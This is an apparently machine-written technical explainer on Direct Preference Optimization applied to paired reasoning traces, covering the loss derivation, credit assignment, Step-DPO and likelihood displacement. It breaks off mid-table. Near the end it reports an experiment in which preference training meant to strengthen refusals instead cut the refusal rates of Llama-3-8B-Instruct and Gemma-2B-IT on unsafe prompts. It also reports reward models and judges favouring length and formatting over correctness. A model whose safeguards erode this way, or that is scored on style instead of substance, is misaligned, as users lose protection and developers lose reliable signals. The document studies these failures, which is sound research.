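# Direct Preference Optimization on paired reasoning traces, and how it shapes a model's style of reasoning

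## Preference pairs, reasoning traces, and the difference between style and outcome

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one labelled as chosen and the other as rejected. Training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* and tested it on sentiment control, summarisation and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to six billion parameters. Developers have since applied it to models that write out their reasoning, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. When both responses in a pair contain a trace, training on the pair can change how the model reasons as well as what it concludes. The model might come to reason at greater length, reason more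 coherently, or take different considerations into account.

Two traces for the same problem differ in dozens of ways, but the label records only which one was preferred.

### Probabilities, imitation and comparison

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. It writes by drawing one, adding it to the text and repeating. The probability of a whole response is therefore a product over its tokens, which Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

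$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here x is the prompt, y is a response of T tokens, and y<sub>&lt;t</sub> stands for the tokens before position t. A product of several hundred numbers below one is too small to handle comfortably, so everyone works with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.36, the product of the three. The natural logarithms of the token probabilities are −0.69, −0.22 and −0.11, which add up to −1.02, the logarithm of 0.36. Every token adds a term that is zero or negative, so long traces have low log-probabilities even when each token is easy to predict. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a trace of 30 tokens has a log-probability of about −3.2 and a trace of 300 tokens about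 −31.6.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest way to change these numbers. Developers collect responses they like and adjust the model to make each token in them more probable. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that the loss is the same as in pretraining, except that it leaves out the prompt's tokens so that the model learns to write responses and not user questions. Because SFT has no rejected response for contrast, it trains the model to copy every token of the response, including any padding. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) shows this copying on synthetic grade-school maths. On problems of 15 operations, a model trained on traces with no wasted steps produced equally lean traces 99.9% of the time. When the training traces all contained unneeded quantities, the model's own traces contained 2.5 unneeded quantities on average, and only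 40% were lean.

Comparisons can show a model what to avoid. The older way to train on comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three phases. Developers start with SFT. Next, people compare pairs of the model's responses, and developers use these comparisons to fit a second network, the reward model, which gives any response a single score. The fit assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers one response depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead gives 73%. In the third phase, the model generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from a frozen copy of the starting model. The literature calls the model being trained the policy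 and the frozen copy the reference model. DPO keeps the pairs, the Bradley-Terry assumption and the reference model, but it doesn't use a separate reward model or generate new responses during training. Instead, it fits the policy directly to the pairs with one classification loss.

### One problem, four traces

A train ticket costs £40. The price rises by 10% and then falls by 10%. What does the ticket cost now? Here are four traces that a model might write.

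| | Terse | Exploratory |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40 × 1.1 = 44. 44 × 0.9 = 39.60. The answer is £39.60. | Ten per cent of 40 is 4, so the price goes up to 44. Then it drops by ten per cent, which should bring it back to 40. Wait, the second ten per cent comes off 44, so it is 4.40. 44 − 4.40 = 39.60. Let me check: 40 × 1.1 × 0.9 = 39.60. The answer is £39.60. |
| Wrong | 40 + 4 = 44. 44 − 4 = 40. The answer is £40. | Ten per cent of 40 is 4, so the price goes up to 44. Then it drops by ten per cent. Wait, ten per cent of what? The ticket cost 40, so it is 4 again. 44 − 4 = 40. Let me check: up 4 and down 4 makes no change. The answer is £40. |

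The outcome of a trace is what it arrives at, here a price. Its style is how it gets there and how it is worded. Four traces make six possible pairs:

- Outcome differs and style matches: correct terse with wrong terse, or correct exploratory with wrong exploratory.
- Style differs and outcome matches: the two correct traces together, or the two wrong ones.
- Both differ: correct exploratory with wrong terse, or correct terse with wrong exploratory.

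Either trace in a pair can be the chosen one, which makes twelve training examples in all. Researchers build even the ones that look perverse, such as a wrong trace chosen over a correct one. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models on all four combinations of correct and incorrect traces to find out how much it matters whether the label agrees with the answer key.

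*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) used a grid of this kind to test reward models. It took one right and one wrong response to each prompt and had a language model rewrite both, giving three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Crossing the styles gives nine pairings per prompt. In the maths portion, right and wrong responses in the same style have similar lengths (319 and 321 tokens on average for the concise ones), so length is a poor guide to correctness in those pairs. Pairs in which the wrong response has the richer style help reveal whether a scorer relies on length or formatting. As *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains, such a scorer will do well when those features favour the right response and badly when they favour the wrong one. Skywork-Reward, a leading reward model in 2024, picked the right response in only 46.6% of the pairs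 where the wrong response had the richer style, slightly below the 50% expected by chance.

Pairs that differ in both style and outcome are also the easiest to make. RM-Bench criticises earlier benchmarks for often taking the better response from a strong model and the worse one from a weak model, which lets a scorer choose correctly by recognising the strong model's style without judging the content. People assembling training data can build pairs the same way.

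### Where style stops

Length and Markdown are easy to classify as style, since adding a bullet point doesn't make a calculation correct. Checking a step is harder to classify. In the correct exploratory trace, the word "wait" introduces a step that identifies a mistake, whereas in the wrong trace it introduces a step that keeps the mistake, and the "check" that follows only repeats it. A developer who wants short outputs might cut both passages as padding, but one who wants accuracy would keep only the first and would need a method that can tell them apart.

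Simple measurements can't tell the two exploratory ticket traces apart, because both would score on a fixed word list. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) used such a list to count habits in traces, with "wait" and "hold on" standing for backtracking and "verify" and "double-check" for self-verification. In the base model, verification words were more common in correct traces, at 3.33 per thousand tokens compared with 1.98 in incorrect ones. Ten training steps later, they were more common in incorrect traces, at 3.67 compared with 1.65 in correct ones.

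The rubric in *Critique-GRPO* (2025) uses a judge model to count the verification steps in a trace and, if the final answer is right, decide whether the checking contributed to it. That second judgment is closer to what a developer wants to know, but the judge infers it from the text. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* that a visible trace suggests how the model got its answer but doesn't prove the mechanism.

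Soundness is even harder to classify. Suppose a fifth trace reads: "A rise and a fall always cost forty pence, so the answer is £39.60." The answer is right but the reasoning is invalid. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* reports that a model trained only on valid traces still attached invalid ones to 0.5% of its correct answers at 15 operations, 7.5% at 20 and 31.6% at 23. If outcome means the final answer and style means everything else, then the validity of an argument counts as style, which few people would accept. Lambert describes preference tuning as largely a matter of style, but also argues that style is bound up with the information itself and that "just style" undersells it. A developer therefore has to judge where style ends for each purpose. A habit counts as mere style only once someone has decided, or preferably tested, that it has no effect relevant to that purpose.

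### Who or what picks the winner

Somebody or something has to decide which trace is the chosen one, and the choice of labeller limits what the label can be about.

People were the original labellers, but they are slow and find long technical traces taxing. The annotation protocol of *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes many pairs as extremely ambiguous and has annotators discard a pair when they can't determine a preference. It also lets them consult search engines and frontier language models, so a "human" label may partly reflect a model's output. *TaP* (2025) compared labellers on 300 random samples and found that people and language models agreed between about 80% and 90.33% of the time, while the language models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time. High agreement suggests that the labels contain little noise, but the labellers could agree because they judge substance alike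 or because they like the same kind of prose.

For maths and code, a program can compare the final answer with a known one or run the tests. *Forward versus Backward* (2026) uses this kind of check. It samples several traces per problem from Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct until it has both a correct and an incorrect one, then labels the correct one chosen. The main advantage of checking only the answer is that tone can't affect the label, but the check also ignores the reasoning, so it would pass the forty-pence trace. Li and colleagues note that rule-based checkers also sometimes reject equivalent answers, as a crude checker might reject "39.6" when the known answer is "£39.60". The pairs can still differ in style even though the checker ignores it. If a model tends to ramble when it can't solve a problem, its incorrect traces will be longer than its correct ones, and the pairs will carry that length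 difference.

Where no answer key exists, developers often use a judge model, and the criteria in its prompt matter a good deal. In an example from *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), the judge looks for customer service replies that are courteous, clear and concise, which are mostly criteria of style. *Thomson* (2026) instead gives the judge the expert-written document behind each question, so that it can reject a strong-sounding candidate that the document doesn't support. A reward model can fill the same role by scoring responses. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) describes the usual method, which is to sample a handful of responses, often five, and pair the highest-scoring one with the lowest.

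A written rule can also decide which trace is preferred. Some rules need no judgement, such as "of two correct traces, choose the shorter". Others are rubrics that a person writes and a model applies, which Rafailov and colleagues mention in connection with training for harmlessness. A mechanical rule is appealing because its author knows exactly what it rewards, though the traces it selects may still differ from the rejected ones in other ways. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) proposes, as future work, a stricter design in which the two traces differ at only one reasoning step.

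Finally, the label can come from which model wrote the trace, without anyone reading the traces. Lee and colleagues built one dataset by choosing every trace from a 7-billion-parameter model over its counterpart from a 3-billion-parameter one, without checking any answers. In *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026), four large models each solved a set of programming problems, and then the same four models each wrote a reconstructed trace to fit every finished response. The original trace is always chosen and the reconstruction always rejected. With 433 problems and sixteen combinations of solver and reconstructor, that makes 6,928 pairs. Both traces in a pair belong to the same final response, so an answer checker would score them equally.

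Labels of this last sort combine every difference between one writer and another. Li and colleagues list what a student model can pick up from a teacher's traces besides answers: how the teacher breaks down problems, expresses uncertainty, formats its output and uses tools, and when it stops. Some developers try to exclude these differences by sampling from the model they are about to train, which gives on-policy data. Thomson does so explicitly to avoid importing a teacher's voice.

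### What the label leaves open

Suppose a developer trains on the correct exploratory ticket trace as chosen and the wrong terse one as rejected. The developer wants the model to learn to take the second ten per cent from the new price. But the label fits other lessons equally well, such as "write more", "say *wait* somewhere in the middle", "finish with a line that begins *let me check*", or even "avoid whole numbers of pounds". DPO uses the log-probabilities of entire traces, so every token where the two differ enters the comparison, whatever difference the labeller had in mind.

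When the traces in a pair differ in several ways, the pair alone doesn't show which differences the model learns. A higher score on problems like those in training doesn't show this either, because the intended and accidental differences may still occur together. Finding out requires training sets that vary one difference while holding the others fixed, or later tests that separate the differences, such as a problem where the long, self-checking trace is wrong.

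## The DPO loss, derived and applied to a pair of traces

RLHF fits a reward to people's comparisons and then trains a policy to score well on it. Rafailov and colleagues algebraically combined the two stages into a single loss, which a developer can compute from the log-probabilities of the two traces in a pair. The derivation uses only logarithms, exponentials and one standard inequality.

### From comparisons to a loss

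Suppose every response y to a prompt x has a reward r(x, y), a number that nobody observes and that expresses how good the response is. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a labeller prefers y<sub>1</sub> to y<sub>2</sub> is

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>), which turns any number into a probability.

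RLHF then looks for the policy π that earns a high reward without moving far from the reference model π<sub>ref</sub>:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the responses that the policy generates. The second contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over those same responses, of log π(y | x) − log π<sub>ref</sub>(y | x). It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that are unlikely under the reference model. Beta sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence. Without the penalty, the policy could drift towards responses unlike those used to fit the reward model, where the reward scores are unreliable, or produce only a few high-scoring responses.

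This problem has an exact solution. Both terms are averages over the policy's responses, so we can combine them and divide by −β. The task is now to minimise the average of

$$\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} = \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}$$

The denominator on the right is almost a probability distribution over responses, except that its values don't add up to one. Dividing it by its total, Z(x), fixes that. The quantity to minimise is then the KL divergence between the policy and this rescaled distribution, minus log Z(x), which the policy can't affect. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical (Gibbs' inequality). The best policy is therefore the rescaled distribution itself:

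$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy's probability for each response is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, equally likely under the reference model, with rewards of 1 and 0. The best policy produces the better response 73% of the time when beta is 1, 88% when beta is 0.5, and more than 99.99% when beta is 0.1.

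The obstacle is Z(x), which mathematicians call the partition function. It sums over every response that the model could write, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10<sup>1500</sup> possible responses of exactly 300 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues avoid computing it by solving the equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

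The last term depends on the prompt and not on the response. Both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt, so the term is the same for both, and it disappears when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one reward from the other. What remains contains only the policy and the reference model. The final step is to put the policy in training, π<sub>θ</sub>, in the place of the unknown optimum (θ stands for the network's weights) and adjust it to make the observed labels as probable as possible. Beta times the change in a response's log-probability since training began is its implicit reward:

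$$\hat r(y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The margin, m, is the implicit reward of the chosen response, y<sub>w</sub> (the winner), minus that of the rejected one, y<sub>l</sub> (the loser). The policy gives the observed label a probability of σ(m), so the loss on one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l)$$

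and training lowers its average over all the pairs.

The derivation assumes that the policy can represent any distribution. A real network trained on a few thousand pairs only approximates this, so the link to RLHF's optimum holds exactly only in the ideal case.

### The gradient and a worked pair

Training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. For one pair with margin m, the gradient is

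$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,(g_w - g_l)$$

Here g<sub>w</sub> and g<sub>l</sub> are the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, the directions in which changing the weights raises each log-probability fastest.

Read aloud, this means: raise the chosen trace, lower the rejected one, and scale both pushes by a weight, σ(−m), that shrinks as the margin grows. The weight is the probability that the current implicit rewards give to the wrong ordering. A badly misranked pair has a weight near one, and a pair that the policy already separates widely has a weight near zero. Rafailov and colleagues report that a naive version without this weighting can make the model degenerate. (An appendix to their paper prints the weight with its terms swapped, which would make it grow with the margin. The main text has it the right way round.)

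Suppose beta is 0.1 and training has changed the log-probabilities of two traces as follows.

| | Chosen trace | Rejected trace |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the reference model | −120 | −110 |
| Log-probability under the policy | −118 | −115 |
| Change | +2 | −5 |
| Implicit reward | 0.2 | −0.5 |

The margin is 0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.7. The loss is −log σ(0.7), about 0.40, and the gradient weight is σ(−0.7), about 0.33. Before training, the policy and the reference model were the same, so for every pair both implicit rewards were zero, the loss was 0.69 and the weight was 0.5.

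The implicit rewards now rank this pair correctly, but the policy is still more likely to write the rejected trace. That trace was about 22,000 (e<sup>10</sup>) times as probable as the chosen one under the reference model, and after training it is still about 20 (e<sup>3</sup>) times as probable. DPO compares each trace's probability with its probability under the reference model, so a positive margin shows that the chosen trace has become more likely relative to the rejected one, though it may still be less likely overall. The margin would also be 0.7 if the chosen trace's log-probability had fallen by 3 and the rejected trace's by 10, an example of what researchers call likelihood displacement.

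Beta also determines how far apart training pulls two traces before the weight on the pair becomes small. At a margin of 2, the weight has fallen to 0.12. To reach that margin, the two log-ratios must differ by 20 with a beta of 0.1, but by only 4 with a beta of 0.5. A smaller beta therefore permits larger departures from the reference model, as it did in the original objective. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation.

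Small changes per token can add up to such differences in long traces. If both traces have 2,000 tokens, an average increase of 0.005 per token in one and an equal decrease in the other produce a difference of 20. Length-normalised losses divide by the number of tokens to remove this effect.

### What "no separate reward model" means

DPO removes the reward model from the training loop, but a reward model often still supplies the preference labels. *Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026), for instance, used a reward model called ArmoRM to pick the best and worst of five responses to each prompt. The loss doesn't use ArmoRM's scores, but they determine which response in each pair it favors, so any bias ArmoRM has toward length or formatting would pass into the data.

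The trained policy is also a reward model. Anyone who has the policy and the reference model can compute the implicit reward of any response, including one that neither model wrote. *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes using this implicit reward after training as an independent scoring function. In *Step-DPO*, Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024) used implicit rewards to test how well trained policies distinguished preferred from undesirable maths outputs in held-out data, and found that policies trained with ordinary DPO did poorly.

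Rafailov and colleagues prove that any reward function can be rewritten as beta times a log ratio without changing the preferences or the best policy it produces, provided the reference model gives every response some probability. The rewritten reward may differ from the original by a constant that depends on the prompt. Adding five points to every response to one prompt changes no comparison within that prompt, so preference pairs can't be used to determine this constant. We can therefore use implicit rewards to rank two traces for the ticket problem, but not to compare a ticket trace with a trace for another problem.

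The original experiments date from before developers routinely trained models on long reasoning traces. In one, GPT-2-large continued the openings of film reviews. A sentiment classifier both labelled the pairs and served as the true reward, so Rafailov and colleagues could measure how much reward each method earned for a given KL divergence. Across 22 training runs, DPO earned the most at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, had access to the classifier's true scores. GPT-4 judged DPO's summaries of Reddit posts better than human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. In single-turn dialogue, DPO did about as well as or better than sampling 128 responses and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest.

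The summarisation test also shows how much a judge's stylistic preferences can affect the result. GPT-4 picked longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. It chose DPO's summary over PPO's 47% of the time when the prompt asked only which summary better covered the important points. When the prompt also asked for concision, the figure rose to 54%, so DPO appeared to be ahead instead of PPO. Human raters chose DPO's summary 58% of the time.

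Rafailov and colleagues left open how well a DPO policy generalises beyond its training prompts compared with a policy trained on an explicit reward model. In their initial test, they ran the Reddit-trained summarisers on news articles, where DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries 36% of the time and PPO's did so 26% of the time. Because the test changed the subject matter but not the task, it is weak evidence on whether a habit of reasoning learned from maths pairs will carry over to law or medicine.

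### One label for thousands of tokens

Because the log-probability of a trace is a sum over its tokens, so is its implicit reward:

$$\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Each term is one token's share of the implicit reward, and the loss depends only on the totals. In the worked pair, the chosen trace's log-probability rose by 2. If the trace has 400 tokens, each token's log-probability could have risen by 0.005, or a single token's probability could have risen from 0.1 to 0.74 while the others did not change. The loss would be 0.40 in both cases.

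The label pushes equally on every token's log-probability. At the start of training with a beta of 0.1, a small rise in any chosen token's log-probability lowers the loss at a rate of 0.05 per unit, whether that token is the decisive digit or a comma. But a token that the model already predicts with 99% confidence has almost no room to rise, while an uncertain one can move a long way. All the tokens also share the same network weights, so the pushes on a phrase accumulate if it appears mostly in chosen traces and roughly cancel if it appears equally often on both sides of the dataset in similar contexts. Because the label doesn't identify individual tokens, any credit that particular tokens receive comes from patterns of this kind.

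Terms from a shared prefix cancel exactly. The two exploratory ticket traces both begin "Ten per cent of 40 is 4, so the price goes up to 44. Then it drops by ten per cent". Each token in this prefix follows the same text in both traces, so it contributes the same term to both sums, and subtraction removes it from the loss and the gradient. The prefix gives the model context but no direct training signal. Once the traces differ, even identical wording may no longer cancel exactly. Both traces later contain the words "Let me check", but one follows 39.60 and the other follows 40, so the model may give the words different probabilities.

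The remainder after the split includes every other difference between the traces, from the step that takes ten per cent of 44 to the decimal point in the answer. One margin can't determine hundreds of separate terms, so the loss can't identify which sentence made the trace better.

The original derivation treats a whole response as one choice. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) offers a more hopeful theory, which treats every token as a separate choice that depends on the text so far and arrives at the same loss. At the optimum, a token's share of the implicit reward equals any reward for the token itself plus the change it makes to the expected value of what follows. In the ticket trace, the words "comes off 44" should then earn credit, because a correct answer becomes much more likely once the model has written them.

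The paper also reports that DPO assigns some credit to tokens in practice. But the result describes a policy that has fully learned the preferences, which would take comparisons between many continuations from the same point, far more than a dataset with one pair per problem provides. Even a complete set of preferences would leave the underlying token rewards uncertain, since moving some reward from a token to the tokens that follow it leaves the total for each trace unchanged.

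Measurements of which tokens get the credit are mixed. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which the token-level implicit reward gave too much importance to punctuation and line breaks. They attribute this to early training, because the tokens with the largest implicit rewards keep changing during a DPO run and their ranking gradually approaches the final one. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because any ranking that settles will approach its final state whether or not that state is sensible.

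Their remedy gives more weight to tokens with large implicit rewards and accounts for the reference model's uncertainty at each position. On one version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, from 40.8% with DPO to 50.6%, but lowered the score on MT-Bench, another chat benchmark, from 8.2 to 6.9. Redistributing credit changes the resulting model, but neither benchmark measures whether the right sentences received the credit.

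### Narrowing the contrast to one step

Lai and colleagues observe that most wrong maths solutions start correctly and go wrong somewhere in the middle. If a developer samples the chosen and rejected solutions separately, their correct opening steps will rarely match word for word. These steps therefore don't cancel in the loss, and training lowers the probability of the rejected solution's correct opening along with its mistake.

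Step-DPO uses pairs with identical openings. Each training example consists of a problem, a run of correct steps, and two candidates for the next step, one right and one wrong. The loss has the same form as the standard DPO loss, but the prompt includes the initial correct steps and the responses are just the two candidates.

To build the pairs, Lai and colleagues had a model solve problems in numbered steps and kept the solutions with wrong answers. People or GPT-4 then located the first mistaken step, which became the rejected one. The model then wrote several new continuations from just before the mistake, and the first step of a continuation that reached the right answer became the chosen one. A continuation can reach the right answer despite a faulty step, so they also describe a further check on the chosen steps. The final dataset has about 10,000 pairs. Training on the model's own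 corrections worked slightly better than training on GPT-4's. Accuracy on MATH, a set of competition-style problems, was 55.8% with the model's corrections and 55.1% with GPT-4's.

In a comparison using 5,000 training examples, Qwen2-7B-SFT scored 54.8% on MATH before preference training, 55.0% after DPO and 55.8% after Step-DPO. The corresponding scores for a 72-billion-parameter model were 61.7%, 62.5% and 64.1%. For the smaller model, Step-DPO's advantage over DPO is about 40 out of 5,000 MATH problems.

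Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Step-DPO*, tested Step-DPO on four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. After preference training, changes in accuracy on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, ranged from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 1.9. Ordinary DPO did far worse, cutting Qwen2-7B-SFT's accuracy on MATH from 53.9% to 20.0%. Lai and colleagues had measured a small improvement from ordinary DPO on the same model, but the two teams used different pairs and settings. Xu and colleagues used a beta of 0.05, while the earlier work used 0.4 for Step-DPO at this model size. The collapse therefore can't be attributed to whole-solution pairs alone.

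Xu and colleagues also argue that Step-DPO is a way of building data, because it leaves the loss unchanged and ignores every step except one. Their method compares whole solutions but multiplies each step's part of the gradient by a weight. In a chosen solution, the steps that look most reliable get the strongest push upwards, and in a rejected solution, the steps that look most doubtful get the strongest push downwards. The method raised accuracy on the two benchmarks by 1.0 to 3.7 points over the starting models.

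The weights come from a process reward model, which scores individual steps. Xu and colleagues trained it without having anyone inspect the steps. They used 32 solutions per problem and marked every step of a solution as good if the final answer was right and as bad if it was wrong. The step scores therefore derive from the same answer check that could have labelled the whole solutions, and their added detail comes from patterns across many solutions.

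Other methods get their step labels elsewhere. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) judges a step by whether continuations sampled from it lead to the correct answer. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists tree search, stronger language models and CausalFlow as further sources. CausalFlow intervenes on steps to find the one that caused a failure, then pairs it with a validated correction. According to *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), Step-Controlled DPO instead generates faulty reasoning from a step selected in advance, so the developer knows where the error begins.

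Theory also supports comparing continuations of a shared prefix. *GPO* (2025) considers pairs in which the reference model wrote both next steps and the label favours the one with the higher advantage. A step's advantage is how much better the expected result is after that step than on average from the same point. For such pairs, the best policy under DPO is the one that a form of reinforcement learning would reach by imitating each step in proportion to the exponential of its advantage divided by beta. The label then reflects the step's effect on the rest of the solution, which comparing two complete solutions can't isolate. Estimating the advantage well requires many continuations from every point, which takes a lot of compute.

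Even a pair of single steps can differ in style. In the example that Lai and colleagues print, the model must reduce −2505 to a positive remainder on division by 12. The rejected step uses a sound method, adding 12 until the number is positive, but miscalculates −2505 + 12 × 210 as 30 instead of 15. The chosen step divides by 12, explains why the remainder can't be negative, and adds 12 to get 3. It is correct, but it is also several times as long, uses a different method and contains a sentence beginning with "However". A model trained on this pair might learn to calculate more carefully, but it might equally learn to prefer division or to write longer explanations.

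## Theory and tests of how the loss can improve while the model gets worse

The DPO loss on a pair depends only on the margin, so changing both log-probabilities by the same amount does not change the loss. Suppose training lowers the chosen trace's log-probability by 10 and the rejected trace's by 30. With a beta of 0.1, the implicit rewards are −1 and −3, the margin is 2, and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to about 0.13. Yet the model is now about 22,000 times (e<sup>10</sup>) less likely to write the chosen trace.

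### Where the lost probability goes

The probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, so when both traces in a pair become less likely, other responses become more likely. The chosen trace had almost no probability to begin with, since a log-probability of −120 is a probability of about 10<sup>−52</sup>. Its decline matters because the same weights produce every similar trace, and many of those may have become less likely too.

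*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that when Pythia-410M, a small open model, was trained on dialogue preferences, the chosen and rejected log-probabilities both fell while the gap between them widened. Probability became concentrated on outputs in which the model was already confident. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes it as a loss of probability from every response except the most confident one. This happens because of how a model turns scores into probabilities. Pushing down one token raises the scores of the others in proportion to their current probabilities, so a token at 0.8 gains eight times as much score as a token at 0.1. A chosen trace from another model, full of words that this model rarely uses, is therefore unlikely to gain much of the probability that the rejected trace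 loses.

### Likelihood displacement

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses while the loss goes down. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. The models they tested had between one and eight billion parameters and are now several generations old, so the rates below are historical.

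The smallest test used one-word answers. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. After a round of SFT on the preferred answers, Razin and colleagues trained the model with DPO on a single prompt. They did ten of these runs, each with a different prompt. The probabilities below show the largest fall during training, averaged over the runs.

| Model | Preference | Probability of the preferred word | Notable words that gained |
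|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes, and a variant of No |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes, Yeah, and variants of No |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never, and variants of Sure |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of Yes |

The shift in probability in the last row is benign. In the other three rows, where the two words have similar meanings, probability also moved to words with the opposite meaning.

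The explanation is geometric. At each position, the network condenses the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden embedding. Each token has its own list, and its score is the inner product of the two (multiply matching entries and add). Training the model to prefer No to Never shifts the hidden embedding in the direction of No's list minus Never's. For example, if No is (2, 0), Never is (3, 1) and Yes is (−2, 0), then No minus Never is (−1, −1). A shift by that amount changes the score of No by −2, Never by −4 and Yes by +2. No gains on Never, as intended, but Yes gains on both. Never is the stronger negative, so moving the embedding away from it also moves it away from No.

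For longer responses, the hidden embeddings matter too. Razin and colleagues add up the embeddings at every position of the chosen response to get H<sub>w</sub>, do the same for the rejected one to get H<sub>l</sub>, and define the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score as

$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

A higher score predicts a larger fall in the likelihood of the chosen response. The test used groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a set of chat preferences, taken at five points in the ranking by score, with a separate training run for each group. Ranking the groups by score gave the same order as ranking them by displacement, and chosen responses in low-scoring groups became more likely. High-scoring pairs often had a rejected response longer than the chosen one, because extra length adds positive terms to the first product. Datasets meant to shorten a model's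 reasoning deliberately pair a longer rejected response with a shorter chosen one.

A second experiment aimed only to make models refuse unsafe prompts. The model wrote two responses to each prompt, and a judge model marked each response as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred to non-refusals, and a reward model chose between two responses of the same kind. Both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. Training on these pairs lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4% and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%.

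Breaking the ties at random gave similar results, so the reward model's preferences did not cause the drop. Training only on pairs of two refusals also lowered the refusal rates, even though the responses in each pair differed in style and not in outcome. Training only on pairs of two non-refusals lowered them too.

### Gradient entanglement

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, describe the same coupling through gradients. One small DPO step moves the weights along g<sub>w</sub> − g<sub>l</sub>, the chosen gradient minus the rejected one. To a first approximation, the log-probabilities then change by

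$$\text{chosen: } C\big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\big), \qquad \text{rejected: } C\big(g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

where C is a positive number (the step size times beta times the weight σ(−m)). The inner product g<sub>w</sub> · g<sub>l</sub> is large when raising one trace would also raise the other. The chosen trace rises only if this product is smaller than ‖g<sub>w</sub>‖², and the rejected trace falls only if it is smaller than ‖g<sub>l</sub>‖². When one of these conditions fails, the two probabilities move together. Some made-up values show the three cases, with changes in units of C:

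| ‖g<sub>w</sub>‖² | ‖g<sub>l</sub>‖² | g<sub>w</sub> · g<sub>l</sub> | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 3 | +1 | −6 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | −1 | −4 |
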